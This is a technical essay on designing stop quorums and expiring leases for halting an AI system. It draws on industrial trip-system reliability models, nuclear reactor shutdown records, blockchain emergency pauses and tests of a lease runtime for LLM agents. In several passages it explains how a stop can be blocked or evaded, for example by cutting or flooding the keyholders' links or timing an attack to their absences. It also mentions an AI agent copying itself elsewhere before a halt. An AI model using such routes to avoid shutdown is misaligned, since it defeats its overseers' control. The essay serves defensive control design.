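| | Stop on order | Stop on expiry | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to halt on a working network | 7 seconds | Up to 605 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Time to halt when the link is cut | No limit | Up to 605 seconds | Up to 605 seconds |
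| Effect of a long cut when nobody wants a stop | Keeps running | False stop | False stop |
| Who can block a stop | Five silent keyholders, or anyone who cuts the link | Five corrupt keyholders who keep signing renewals | Five corrupt keyholders who keep signing renewals |
| Who can cause a false stop | Three corrupt signers | Three silent keyholders, or anyone who cuts the link | Any of these |
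| What needs a time bound for a deadline to hold | Network and halting process | Clock and halting process | Clock and halting process; also the network for a fast halt |

The combination stops the machine quickly when the network works and by a deadline when it doesn't, but it can suffer every kind of false stop that affects either design alone.

An attacker who controls the link might let renewals through and drop stop orders. To defeat this, keyholders who sign a stop order must also stop renewing. Stop orders and renewals then need the same overlap as stop and restart orders, since a renewal, like a restart, gives the machine permission to run:

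k + q ≥ n + b + 1.

With two corrupt keyholders, k = 3 would require all seven to sign every renewal, so any one of them could halt the service by refusing to sign. Requiring five signatures for both the stop and the renewal would also satisfy the condition, but the fast stop would then need five signers.

False stops do less harm if an expired lease doesn't shut everything down at once. Gilbert and Lynch suggest giving different operations different guarantees, for example by keeping a database readable during a partition while blocking changes to it. East could hold a one-hour lease to answer hospitals' questions and a one-minute lease to send files to outside addresses. A two-minute break in the link would interrupt only the file transfers. On the night of the alarm, the keyholders could have stopped the transfers within 65 seconds by refusing to renew the shorter lease, while the hospitals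 kept their service. The controlled machine would have to enforce the two leases separately. If the answers could do serious harm, they would need the short lease too.

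## What reliability models and industrial trip systems show

To estimate how likely forged and blocked stops are, suppose each of the seven keyholders has a probability p = 0.01 of being compromised and a = 0.1 of being absent, independently of the others. Both figures are illustrative. An attacker can forge a stop if at least k keyholders are compromised, and absences block a stop if at least 8 − k keyholders are away:

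P(forge) = Σ C(7, i) pⁱ (1 − p)⁷⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to 7,

P(block) = Σ C(7, j) aʲ (1 − a)⁷⁻ʲ, summed from j = 8 − k to 7.

C(7, i) is the number of ways to choose i keyholders out of seven.

| k | Chance that a stop can be forged | Chance that absences block a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.0000001 |
| 2 | 0.0020 | 0.0000064 |
| 3 | 0.000034 | 0.00018 |
| 4 | 0.00000034 | 0.0027 |
| 5 | 0.000000002 | 0.026 |
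| 6 | 0.000000000007 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 0.00000000000001 | 0.52 |

Counting worst cases made k = 4 the balanced choice, but here k = 3 has the smallest total risk because absence is ten times as likely as compromise. Requiring four signatures is better only if a forged stop counts about 76 times as heavily as a blocked one, and requiring two is better only if a blocked stop counts about 12 times as heavily as a forged one. These weights have to reflect when each failure can do harm as well as how much harm it does, since a thief with enough keys can strike at any time, while a quorum that cannot act does damage only when the company needs a stop.

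The last column leaves out compromised keyholders who stay silent. Including them raises the chance of a blocked stop from 0.00018 to 0.00027 for k = 3. The assumption of independence matters far more, as engineers who build automatic shutdown systems for industrial plants have found.

### Voting among sensors

Suppose a plant shuts down, or trips, when a sensor detects too much pressure in a tank. With only one sensor, a false alarm stops production, and a failed sensor leaves the plant running in an emergency. Engineers therefore install several sensors and combine their signals by voting. In a 1-out-of-2 arrangement, either of two sensors can trip the plant. A 2-out-of-2 arrangement needs both, and a 2-out-of-3 arrangement needs any two of three.

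A failure to trip corresponds to a blocked stop, and a spurious trip, which happens without a real emergency, corresponds to a false stop. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, give the fault tolerance of a k-out-of-n arrangement as n − k for failures to trip and k − 1 for spurious trips, the same as for a stop quorum. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, list the harms of spurious trips as lost production, stress on equipment and hazards while the system is being restored.

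The standard simplified formulas use four quantities:

- λ_DU is the rate at which a sensor suffers dangerous undetected failures, which leave it unable to signal without anyone noticing.
- τ is the time between the tests that reveal such failures.
- λ_SO is the rate at which a sensor signals falsely ("spurious operation").
- MTTR is the mean time to repair a sensor that is signaling falsely.

The chance that a sensor has silently failed by time t after its last test is about λ_DU·t, which averages λ_DU·τ/2 over the test interval τ. A 1-out-of-2 arrangement fails only if both sensors have failed, which has probability (λ_DU·t)² and averages (λ_DU·τ)²/3. A 2-out-of-3 arrangement fails if both sensors in any of its three pairs have failed, so its average is three times as large.

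A 2-out-of-3 arrangement trips spuriously when one sensor signals falsely and a second does the same before the first is repaired. Any of the three sensors can be first and either of the other two second, which gives the factor of 3 × 2 = 6 in the formula.

*Calculation of PFD using RBD*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, uses an example in which the rate of dangerous undetected failures, λ_DU, is one per million hours and the test interval, τ, is one year (8,760 hours). We can extend the example to spurious trips by assuming that each sensor signals falsely once per 100,000 hours and takes eight hours to repair.

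| Arrangement | Average probability of failure on demand | Value | Spurious trips per hour | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | λ_DU·τ/2 | 0.0044 | λ_SO | 0.088 |
| 1-out-of-2 | (λ_DU·τ)²/3 | 0.000026 | 2λ_SO | 0.18 |
| 2-out-of-2 | λ_DU·τ | 0.0088 | 2λ_SO²·MTTR | 0.000014 |
| 2-out-of-3 | (λ_DU·τ)² | 0.000077 | 6λ_SO²·MTTR | 0.000042 |

Adding a second sensor reduces either failures on demand or spurious trips, but increases the other. A third sensor makes it possible to reduce both. Compared with a single sensor, 2-out-of-3 voting makes a failure on demand 57 times less likely and spurious trips about 2,000 times rarer.

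### Common causes

These formulas assume that the sensors fail independently. A common-cause failure disables several at once, for example when a technician miscalibrates all three on the same morning. The beta-factor model assumes that a fraction β of each sensor's failures come from causes that hit every sensor together. The group then behaves like a set of independent sensors plus one imaginary component whose failure defeats the vote. For 2-out-of-3 voting,

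probability of failure on demand ≈ ((1 − β)·λ_DU·τ)² + β·λ_DU·τ/2,

spurious trips per hour ≈ 6((1 − β)·λ_SO)²·MTTR + β·λ_SO.

With β = 10 percent for both kinds of failure, the example becomes:

| Arrangement | Average probability of failure on demand | Spurious trips per year |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.0044 | 0.088 |
| 1-out-of-2 | 0.00046 | 0.17 |
| 2-out-of-2 | 0.0083 | 0.0088 |
| 2-out-of-3 | 0.00050 | 0.0088 |

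Shared causes add 0.00044 to the failure probability of 2-out-of-3 voting, nearly six times the 0.000077 it would be without them. A single sensor is then only about nine times as likely to fail as the voting system, down from 57 times. Adding sensors would hardly help, because the shared term doesn't depend on their number. It limits the improvement over a single sensor to a factor of 1/β, which is ten here. Even if β were only 1.7 percent, shared causes would account for half of the failures on demand.

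The two kinds of failure can need different values of β. Lundteigen and Rausand mention a stuck actuator, which can keep a shutdown valve from closing but cannot make it close too early. Similarly, a phone outage can keep all seven keyholders from responding without exposing any of their keys.

Voting also doesn't help when every sensor correctly detects something misleading. A flame detector may react to a welder's torch, and a second detector beside it will detect the same flame. Lundteigen and Rausand count such false demands separately and add them at their full rate, whatever the voting arrangement. A misleading incident report from C would affect the keyholders in the same way.

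### The record of nuclear reactors

US nuclear regulators learned about common-cause failures gradually. In the late 1960s, the prevailing estimate was that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed less than once in a million years, because its shutdown system had so many duplicate parts. In 1969 an advisory committee warned that common-cause failures might make these systems less reliable than that. By 1973 the estimated chance that a shutdown system would fail when needed was about 7 in 100,000.

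In 1980, 76 of the 185 control rods at Browns Ferry Unit 3 failed to insert fully. In 1983, the breakers that should have cut power to the control rods at Salem Unit 1 failed to open automatically.

In *Reliability Study*, Eide, Beck and colleagues (1998) examined the shutdown systems of Westinghouse-built US reactors over the period 1984 through 1995. In a typical design, four channels of sensors measure conditions such as pressure, and two of the four must signal a problem to trigger a shutdown. Two separate sets of electronics count the signals, and each can open a breaker that drops the control rods into the core.

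Over 543.7 reactor-years, the systems had to respond to 1,845 unplanned trips and never failed. Adding an estimated 3,262 tests gives 5,107 demands without a system failure. Zero failures do not prove a zero probability of failure, so the study used a standard statistical method that counts zero failures as half a failure. This gives an estimated failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 per demand. The period starts after engineers had modified the breakers in response to Salem, so the record reflects the improved design.

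For a finer estimate, Eide and colleagues combined failure records for individual components in a model of the whole system. The model gave a failure probability of 0.000022 per demand, with a 90 percent uncertainty range from 0.0000058 to 0.000057. Common-cause failures accounted for about 95 percent of that probability. Independent failures alone would have given about one in a million.

The largest contribution, 46 percent, came from two circuit cards that pass the trip signal to the breakers. Each card has an estimated failure probability of 0.00034. If the cards failed independently, both would fail about once in nine million demands. The study instead estimated the probability of a double failure at 0.00001, or once in 100,000 demands. The only recorded double failure of the cards happened during maintenance in 1989, while the reactor was shut down, and the main calculation left it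 out. The estimate therefore relies heavily on failure patterns in other components.

The sensor channels contributed only 24 percent of the estimated failure probability. Most of the rest came from the electronics that count the signals and pass on the result, and from the breakers and rods. A stop quorum could have the same weakness. Choosing a better k doesn't help if both controlled machines run the same faulty signature checker, or if the same supervisor program restarts the AI system at both sites.

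Operators can trip the reactor by hand, using a signal that reaches the breakers without passing through the two cards. Including this option reduced the estimated failure probability by about 75 percent, to 0.0000055. The calculation assumes that operators fail to act in 1 percent of cases when the alarms work, and in 50 percent of cases when most of the alarms have failed.

Each breaker also has two coils that can open it. The first works like a lease, because it needs constant power to hold the breaker closed and the breaker should open if the power fails. The second works like a stop order and opens the breaker when it receives power. At Salem, the first coils failed to open the breakers. The second coils worked only when operators pressed a switch, and regulators later required Westinghouse plants to activate them automatically too. A system that halts by default can therefore fail to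 halt. It can also halt when it shouldn't, which *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* describes as a possible side effect of fail-safe design.

The data on spurious trips are less informative. Idaho National Laboratory's *Rates of Initiating Events at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants 1988–2002* (2003) defines a spurious reactor trip as an automatic trip caused by faulty equipment or human error in the protection system. For example, a technician might vent an instrument line incorrectly and send a false signal. The Westinghouse study didn't analyze spurious trips. Its 1,845 unplanned trips, about 3.4 per reactor-year, had many causes, so the spurious rate must have been lower.

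Idaho National Laboratory's *Initiating Event Rates U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (2023) found a statistically significant decrease in general transients at pressurized-water reactors from 2013 through 2022 (p = 0.009). The laboratory's 2003 definitions list spurious trips as one of 22 types of event in that group, so the decrease doesn't show that spurious trips became rarer.

### From sensors to keyholders

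Shared causes affect stop quorums in the same way. Suppose 10 percent of each keyholder's risk of compromise comes from causes that would expose all seven keys, such as a flaw in their token model, and 10 percent of their absences come from causes that would make all seven keyholders unavailable. With k = 3, the chance that a stop can be forged rises from 0.000034 to 0.0010, and the chance of a blocked stop rises from 0.00018 to 0.010. Raising k to 5 leaves the chance of forgery at about 0.0010 but raises the chance of a blocked stop to 0.029. Buying tokens from different manufacturers would therefore help more than requiring more signatures.

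The 10 percent is a guess. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) derives beta factors for industrial equipment from operating experience, but stop quorums for AI systems have no comparable history. The model also assumes that every shared cause affects every keyholder. In this case, the company's chief executive controls only A, B and C, and keyholders that are AI models may share errors with each other but not with people.

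Regular testing is useful for stop quorums too. A lost token resembles a dangerous undetected failure, because nobody may notice it until the next signature is due. If each keyholder loses a token once in ten years on average, a yearly drill leaves about a 5 percent chance that a given token is missing when needed. A monthly drill reduces this to about 0.4 percent, though drills don't help when keyholders are asleep.

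Once the company knows that B's token is missing, it can choose between two rules that reactor operators use for a sensor channel under test. A bypassed channel doesn't count, while a tripped channel counts as a vote to shut down. In a four-of-seven quorum, a stop would need four signatures from the other six keyholders if B is bypassed, but only three if she is treated as tripped. Bypassing her makes a blocked stop more likely, while treating her as tripped makes forgery easier. Before 1986, Westinghouse plants had to trip channels during these tests. Westinghouse then obtained approval to bypass them instead, where the equipment allowed it.

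Probabilities based on chance failures don't carry over to attackers, who choose their targets. Suppose nobody attacks the quorum 98 percent of the time, but during the other 2 percent an attacker has an even chance of obtaining each key. Each keyholder's probability of compromise is still 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, as in the first table. The chance that at least three are compromised, however, is now

0.02 × 99/128 ≈ 0.015,

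about 450 times the 0.000034 calculated for independent failures. Even a seven-signature rule leaves a chance of 0.00016. These figures are invented too, but they show that each keyholder's average risk isn't enough to determine the risk of forgery.

Attackers also choose when to act. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that a system's average probability of failure on demand is also the average fraction of time it is out of action. The 0.0027 chance of a blocked stop for k = 4 therefore means that fewer than four keyholders are available for about 24 hours a year. An accident is unlikely to happen during those hours, but someone who knows the keyholders' travel plans can time an attack for them.

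## What emergency pauses in blockchain networks show

Blockchain networks have had to stop during attacks whose timing the attackers chose. A blockchain is a ledger shared by many computers, which add transactions in batches called blocks once enough of them agree. The computers that vote, called nodes or validators, belong to different owners. On some networks, a few owners acting together can pause everything, which makes them a stop quorum. The rules are mostly public, and votes are often recorded in the ledger under a block number, so outsiders can check part of what the operators later claim. Each node is both a keyholder and a controlled machine, because it votes on the pause and carries it out.

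### A pause that expires

THORChain is an exchange for swapping coins between blockchains, and its nodes jointly control the vaults that hold the coins. According to THORChain's blog, node operators quickly noticed several early attacks, but either the halt switch they needed did not exist or the administrators hesitated to use it. The developers then let every node trigger a pause.

Under THORChain's *Emergency Procedures*, one node's call stops the network for 720 blocks. At six seconds per block, that is 72 minutes, which THORChain rounds to an hour. Each further call to stop adds 720 blocks, and each call to resume removes 720. A node can make only one call per churn cycle, the period of about three days after which some nodes leave and others join.

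Here k = 1, the setting most exposed to forgery. The time limit compensates by keeping each forged stop short. Suppose a forged stop at the company with seven keyholders would normally last a week, because a restart takes that long to arrange. A 72-minute stop is 1/140 as long, so forged stops could be 140 times as likely without raising the average time lost.

Whether the time limit justifies a lower threshold depends on how independent the keyholders are. With the illustrative probabilities from the reliability model, lowering k from 3 to 2 makes forgery about 60 times as likely, which the time limit more than offsets. Lowering k from 3 to 1 makes forgery 2,000 times as likely, which is more than the time limit can offset. But if a tenth of each keyholder's risk comes from causes that expose all seven keys, lowering k to 1 also makes forgery only about 60 times as likely. The calculation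 assumes that somebody revokes the stolen key after its first use. Otherwise the thief can pause the service again every three days.

The developers had first considered a harsher rule. In THORChain's *[ADD] THORNode Network Timeouts*, a proposal on the project's issue tracker, each call would have paused the network for 300 blocks, or half an hour. Once a third of the nodes had called, the pause would have become permanent, and only two thirds of the nodes or an administrator could have lifted it. For a network of 93 nodes, the number THORChain had during its 2026 emergency, the two rules compare as follows if nobody calls to resume:

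| Nodes that call a pause | Longest pause under the adopted rule | Longest pause under the earlier proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 hours | 0.5 hours |
| 10 | 12 hours | 5 hours |
| 30 | 36 hours | 15 hours |
| 31 | 37 hours | No limit |
| 60 | 72 hours, after which the same nodes can call again | No limit |

Under the proposal, 31 corrupt nodes could have shut the network down permanently. Lifting the pause would have required the votes of all 62 remaining nodes, so if even one was absent, the network would have stayed off unless an administrator stepped in. Under the adopted rule, 31 nodes can pause the network for only a day and a half. The drawback is that a justified pause also expires, perhaps while the operators are still looking for the cause.

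The proposal assumed that nodes would not abuse the button. Each node has to post a deposit in THORChain's own coin, and frequent halts would drive users away and lower the coin's value. The other nodes could also ban a persistent offender. However, the risk to their deposits also discourages nodes from ordering necessary stops.

The adopted rule has no single threshold because each call to pause lengthens the stop. If p nodes call a pause and r nodes call to resume, the network stops for 72 × (p − r) minutes, so a one-day stop needs 20 more nodes calling to pause than to resume. One node can order a short stop immediately, but a longer one requires wider agreement. However, a single corrupt node can immediately cancel the first node's pause, and the network then keeps running until a second node calls a pause.

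For an AI system, the most serious objection is the automatic restart. Someone who wants the system running can bypass the quorum by keeping the keyholders from extending the pause for 72 minutes, for instance by flooding their network. An attacker could also provoke a pause with a decoy and strike after it ends, when some keyholders have already used their call.

### Three votes to halt and four to resume

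THORChain's nodes can also order halts that don't expire. In its report on that year's theft, THORChain (2026) says that three nodes can halt trading or signing, four can overturn the halt, five can reimpose it, and so on. According to the report, a supermajority would take too long to assemble during an attack, while a power that one node could use alone would invite abuse. The operators' manual, *Emergency Procedures*, instead says that a vote on halts needs a supermajority. With 93 nodes that would be 63 votes, so an operator who trusted the manual could give up on a halt that needed only the support of two other nodes.

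The rule was tested publicly after thieves took about $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit on February 21, 2025. The thieves, whom news reports identified as North Korea's Lazarus Group, began swapping the stolen ether for bitcoin on THORChain. THORChain University (2025), a series of updates on the project's blog, records that some nodes wanted to pause ether swaps to gain time to write code to address the problem, while others preferred to keep them running.

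According to The Defiant's *Should THORChain Have Processed Bybit Hack Funds?*, nodes voted to halt the swaps, and other nodes reversed the decision almost immediately. Oleg Petrovsky, a developer at the trading site THORSwap, said three votes had halted the swaps and four had restored them. The thieves converted all of their nearly 500,000 ether within ten days. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said 72 percent of the stolen funds had gone through THORChain.

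THORChain University calls the procedure a simple majority vote. That fits Petrovsky's account if both sides keep adding votes, because the side with more supporters eventually wins. The halt's supporters could have countered the four votes against it with five of their own, but swaps stayed on. So three of some ninety nodes could order a halt, but they could keep it in force only while fewer than four others objected.

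Some nodes openly disagreed with the halt, and nothing indicates that anyone had stolen their keys, so this was not a forged stop or, as far as the record shows, a blocked one. The nodes had a reason to want the swaps to continue, since THORChain earned $5.5 million from the affair, according to The Defiant. The month before, the founder and the node operators had frozen almost $100 million in THORChain's own savings and lending programs when those became insolvent, so they were evidently able to coordinate a stop when the project's survival depended on it. A company whose keyholders earn money from an AI service should expect them to be similarly reluctant to stop it for the sake of outsiders.

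### The halts of May 2026

In the next emergency, node operators wanted to stop the network. A new node joined THORChain on May 13, 2026. Two days later, its operator exploited a flaw in the software that nodes use to jointly sign payments, reconstructed one vault's complete private key, and took about $10.7 million.

The first halts were automatic. Every node continuously compares the coins each vault should hold with the coins it actually holds. If the shortfall exceeds 1 percent and more than 66 percent of the nodes report it, trading on the affected blockchain halts. THORChain reports that the first alarms came within minutes of the theft and that signing and trading had halted on six blockchains after about 52 minutes.

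People reacted later, between 09:08 and 09:41 UTC, when a community member noticed unusual payments and called for a global halt. One node then paused the network, and others followed until 18 to 20 nodes had called pauses. At 72 minutes each, these would add up to between 21.6 and 24 hours. Meanwhile, nodes collected the three votes needed for each of the halts that don't expire. Trading halted at block 26,183,438 and signing one block later. The nodes stopped monitoring outside blockchains about 15 minutes (152 blocks) after the trading halt. About 41 minutes (411 blocks) after it, they halted membership changes so that the attacker's node couldn't leave. The report puts the whole human response at one hour in one passage and two hours in another.

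The automatic check was faster even though it needed two thirds of the nodes and the button needed only one. Lowering k doesn't shorten the time it takes a person to notice a problem. When software casts the votes, a high threshold adds little delay, as long as the software measures the right thing.

Even the automatic halts came after the money had gone. THORChain had introduced a queue that holds large payments for up to an hour so that nodes can pause the network before the coins leave. The queue works only for payments that go through it, and an attacker with the vault's full key can sign payments without the other nodes. The company could similarly make its AI service wait an hour before sending files to an unknown address. This would give the keyholders time to act, unless the service found another way to send the files.

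A few days after the theft, THORChain announced a patch to ensure that certain internal signing procedures stop when the switch for halting signing is on. Apparently some parts of the nodes' software could have kept signing after a valid halt. A drill that halts the whole system might reveal such a fault, which no voting rule would.

Restarting took much longer than stopping. The developers scheduled the repaired software for June 9, 25 days after the theft, and planned an eleven-step restart in which signing would resume at the sixth step and trading at the last. They asked for only about three votes for each step that lifted a halt, perhaps because the network discards old votes when its membership changes. But two of the other steps required every active node to be working, so any one node could delay the restart. Seven nodes failed to come back after the upgrade, and the developers complained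 that they were blocking the recovery.

### A committee with one use of the brake

Lido, a service through which people lend out ether to help secure the Ethereum network, uses longer pauses. A DAO, an organization whose members vote with tokens, controls Lido's rules, and halting a component by vote can take many days. Lido's *CircuitBreaker* describes a contract (a program that runs on the blockchain) that lets a committee pause a component at once. The committee cannot choose how long the pause lasts or end it early. The DAO initially set the length at 21 days and can change it to anything from 5 to 60 days.

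Lido calculated the 21 days from how long its slower decision process takes. Two consecutive votes take about ten days, a mandatory waiting period takes at least four, and seven more allow for analysis and coordination. THORChain's 72 minutes suit operators who can vote within the hour. In both cases the emergency power lasts about as long as it takes a larger group to decide.

The company with seven keyholders could adopt a similar rule, letting any one keyholder pause the service once, for 12 hours, and any five extend the pause. On the night of the alarm, G could then have paused the service at two in the morning, and A, B, C, E and G could have extended the pause at noon, when the regulator's permission and B's new token arrived. D and the thief with F's key could each force one 12-hour outage, or 24 hours in total. If the five hadn't signed by two in the afternoon, though, the service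 would have restarted with the file transfers still unexplained.

CircuitBreaker replaced an earlier contract called GateSeal. A GateSeal worked only once and expired, so Lido had to deploy a new one every year. CircuitBreaker stays in place indefinitely, but once the committee pauses a component, it loses its power over that component until the DAO votes to restore that power. A corrupt committee can therefore pause each component assigned to it once, for a known time.

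The committee must also send a signal, called a heartbeat, at least once per interval, initially one year, to show that it can still sign. If it misses the deadline, it can neither pause anything nor renew its own authority until the DAO reappoints it. This is a compulsory version of the drills that reveal a lost token, and it prevents forgotten keys from staying valid for years. But its default is the opposite of a lease's, because a missed heartbeat leaves the committee unable to halt anything. A designer who worries more about an AI system that nobody can stop would have a missed heartbeat trigger an alarm or bring in a replacement keyholder, instead of removing the power to stop.

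The heartbeat tests whether the committee can sign, but not whether a pause would work. When a committee orders a pause, CircuitBreaker checks that the component has paused and cancels the transaction if it hasn't. But it doesn't check in advance that it has permission to pause the component, and a later software update can take that permission away. Lido leaves this check to the DAO. If the DAO overlooks it, the committee can send its heartbeat on time every year and still find out during an attack that it can't pause the component.

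### Stopping by refusing to sign

Many blockchains can also stop without a stop order. *Mysticeti* (Chursin, 2025), a talk on Sui's consensus protocol, describes the usual assumption behind Sui and similar networks. Validators with up to about a third of the stake (the coins that determine voting weight) may do anything, but those with about two thirds must follow the rules. If a new block needs 67 of 100 equal votes, any 34 validators, the smallest blocking set, can stop the network by not voting.

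This resembles a lease that the validators renew with every block, but a ledger cannot advance without their signatures, so it needs no separate machine to enforce the expiry. THORChain's emergency plan originally relied on refusal too. The developers had to make a public announcement, and a third of the nodes had to switch off critical services by hand. The pause button replaced this slow procedure.

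A ledger that stops this way can also look as if it is still running. THORChain's *Network Halts* warns that the page where trading sites check the network's status may freeze at "halted = false", so the sites need to check whether new blocks are still appearing. Keyholders waiting for a signed confirmation from East should likewise check its date.

Validators can also refuse transactions selectively. If validators with more than a third of the stake ignore one account, its transactions never get the two thirds they need, while other accounts' transactions can still go through. Sui's validators did this after the theft of about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on Sui, on May 22, 2025. The Sui Foundation confirmed that the funds in two of the hacker's accounts were frozen. Bybit's *Blockchain Freezing Exposed* (2025) puts the frozen amount at $162 million and explains that validators added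 the accounts to a list in their local configuration files and restarted their nodes. They couldn't freeze the remaining $61 million or so because the hacker had quickly moved it to other blockchains.

Who made the decision is less clear. In Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui's decentralization to the test*, a Sui Foundation representative said that neither the foundation nor Mysten Labs, the company behind Sui's software, can block addresses or control validators. A commentator in Haotian's *How Did Sui Freeze $160M from a Hacker?* replied that Sui's developers publish the list of blocked addresses and that, as far as he knew, most validators adopt it automatically. If he is right, the network's roughly 113 validators acted much like a single keyholder, and anyone who could persuade or coerce the list's publisher could freeze any account. Crypto Valley Journal raises the possibility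 that a government could ask for such a freeze.

Sui's software had included this power since April 2023, but the public also learned of it only when the validators used it. Researchers at Bybit, a company with an obvious interest in freezing stolen coins, examined 166 blockchains and found that 16 could freeze accounts. Most networks hadn't disclosed such a feature in their public documentation.

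Refusing transfers could hold the money but not return it, because only the account's owner can sign a transfer. Mysten Labs proposed code that would let a recovery payment skip the signature check, then withdrew it within hours after protests. The foundation later put a similar change to a vote of validators, weighted by stake and excluding the foundation's own stake. To pass, the change needed more than half of the stake to vote, either yes or no, and more yes than no. Validators with 90.9 percent of the stake voted yes, and the vote ended early.

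The recovered funds were to go to a wallet that needed four of six signatures. Cetus, the foundation and OtterSec, an auditing firm, would hold two keys each. If each organization uses its two keys together, any two organizations can spend the money without the third, but none can spend it alone. The foundation promised to sign only if another party couldn't.

### A whole network halts

Flow, another blockchain, stopped completely after an attacker found a way to copy coins. Flow (2026) published a detailed timeline, with all times in US Pacific time:

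| Time | Event | Hours since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| December 26, 2025, 23:25 | The attacker installs the first malicious programs | 0 |
| December 26, 23:42 | Large amounts of counterfeit coins go to outside exchanges | 0.3 |
| December 27, 00:06 | The first assets leave for other blockchains | 0.7 |
| December 27, 01:30 | The first warning signal appears | 2.1 |
| December 27, 05:23 | The validators halt the network | 6.0 |
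| December 29, 05:00 | Part of the network accepts transactions again | 53.6 |
| January 2, 2026, 07:00 | The network is fully working | 151.6 |

Nearly four of the first six hours passed between the first warning and the halt, and the attacker made a last transfer two minutes before the halt. The attacker's activity initially looked like a large owner selling coins, and the usual check on the total supply didn't detect it because the attack copied existing coins instead of creating new ones. Validators around the world also had to coordinate the halt. Messages between computers take seconds, so the delay came from people who had to understand the problem and reach one another.

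About $3.9 million escaped, but Flow's validators could still contain most of the damage because nearly all the counterfeit coins were either still on the ledger or in deposits that exchanges had frozen. When the validators first restarted the network, they left 1,060 accounts restricted and gave more than 99.99 percent of accounts full use of it, so the stop became narrower as the investigation progressed.

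Berachain's validators halted their network on November 3, 2025, during an attack on the Balancer exchange and related programs. The project called the halt "purposeful", according to The Block's *Berachain halts network to conduct emergency hard fork* (2025). The validators had the repaired software the next day, but the network had to wait for the companies that connect users to it to upgrade too, according to The Block's *Berachain distributes hard fork binary to address Balancer V2 exploit* (2025). These companies could delay the restart even though they had no vote on it.

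It can be hard to tell from such accounts who ordered a pause. Even a network with thousands of voters may depend on a few people in an emergency. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) distinguishes interventions by a set of signers, by a body with delegated authority and by a governance vote. It moves several cases out of the last group. On the lending service Aave v2, for example, a designated guardian ordered the pause and the community discussed it afterward. On Alpha Homora V2 and Iron Bank, the core team led the response.

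### Gaps in the record

Flow, Berachain, Sui and THORChain in 2026 all managed to stop something. Applying the reactor study's method for records without failures to four successes in four attempts gives an estimated failure probability of about one in ten. That estimate assumes the four are a fair sample, but they are simply well-documented cases. A network that tries to halt and fails may not publish a timeline, and a pause that a single node orders by mistake and cancels a minute later rarely makes the news.

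The operators also evaluate their own performance. THORChain's report concludes that its mechanisms "performed as designed". That is true of the halts, but the first line of defense had failed to stop a newcomer from taking $10.7 million. None of these cases is a clear example of a forged stop, so they don't show whether time limits contain one as well as the arithmetic suggests.

Ledgers are also easier to stop than AI systems. A blockchain advances only while most of its validators keep signing, but an AI service keeps running without signatures unless its designers have built in a lease that must be renewed. THORChain's nodes record their votes on a ledger they already agree on, so a halt takes effect at the same block for all of them. East and West have no shared record to keep their orders in sequence.

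Halting a ledger also preserves the evidence and lets validators repair much of the damage. Flow's validators could find the counterfeit coins and authorize their destruction, and Sui's could return money that had never left the network. An AI agent, by contrast, may already have sent the files or started a copy of itself on a rented server before East and West halt. The closest equivalents in these cases are the coins that reached other blockchains, which the validators' votes did not affect.

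## What tests on AI runtimes and AI voters show

A ledger stops when its validators stop signing, and a lease can make an AI system depend on signatures in the same way. Enclawed, a company that sells security products for AI agents, has built such a lease for agents that launch scientific simulations on computing clusters. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (Metere, 2026) describes the design and the company's own tests of it.

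### A runtime that pauses when its lease lapses

A cluster job consists of many processes that compute together. Enclawed's software starts a supervisor program beside each process. Every second the supervisor sends a heartbeat, a short message reporting whether a security device attached to the machine has detected tampering. The device signs the message. Machines called coordinators answer each heartbeat that reports no tampering with a lease, which they enter in a shared log using the Tendermint consensus protocol. An entry counts only once a quorum of coordinators has signed it. If the lease runs out, the supervisor pauses the process until a new lease arrives. If the device reports tampering, the supervisor kills the process. As with East's ten-minute lease, the machine's own clock times the lease from when the request was sent.

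An administrator can also order a process removed with one signature, so the design combines lease expiry with stop orders at k = 1. The order takes effect once the coordinators have logged it. If too many coordinators are down for the order to be logged, the rest cannot renew leases either, so every process pauses.

| Coordinators | Signatures needed | Corrupt coordinators who still cannot produce conflicting entries | Absent coordinators who still cannot halt the jobs |
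|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

The last two columns follow the formulas for conflicting stop and restart orders, 2q − n − 1 and n − q, and the row for seven coordinators matches the earlier one for q = 5. In groups of two or three, every member has to sign, so the jobs stall if any one of them is down. If each coordinator were independently down 1 percent of the time, the jobs would stall 2 percent of the time with two coordinators, 3 percent with three and 0.06 percent with four.

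One live run showed this fragility when the software, which can promote suitable machines to coordinator as a job grows, promoted one whose coordinator program was not ready. The group then had three coordinators and needed all three signatures, so the log stopped until the new machine was ready. Metere changed the rule so that a candidate must first sign a recent log position to prove that it is running and up to date. In a later test, a group grew from two coordinators to four while a job ran, and kept working without a pause when one of the original two went down.

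Metere also measured how quickly everything pauses when two of four coordinators go down and the quorum is lost:

| What was running | Lease length | From loss of quorum to pause | From the coordinators' restart to resumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 processes of one simulation | 6 seconds | 3.23 seconds | 1.32 seconds |
| 16 AI agents and the simulations they had launched | 10 seconds | 7.8 to 7.9 seconds | 2.0 to 2.1 seconds |

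Both pauses came within the lease length, as expected from the lease arithmetic. The agents stayed paused for 10.2 seconds and sent no requests to their language model in that time. The simulation in the first test resumed where it had stopped and finished normally.

The lease did not measurably slow a test simulation while it was running. Over three repetitions, the computing phase averaged 12.49 seconds without supervision and 12.45 seconds with it, a difference within the normal variation. Starting and ending a supervised job added 2.7 seconds, or 3.4 seconds when the simulation used a graphics processor. That is a large addition to a six-second job but less than 0.1 percent of an hour-long one.

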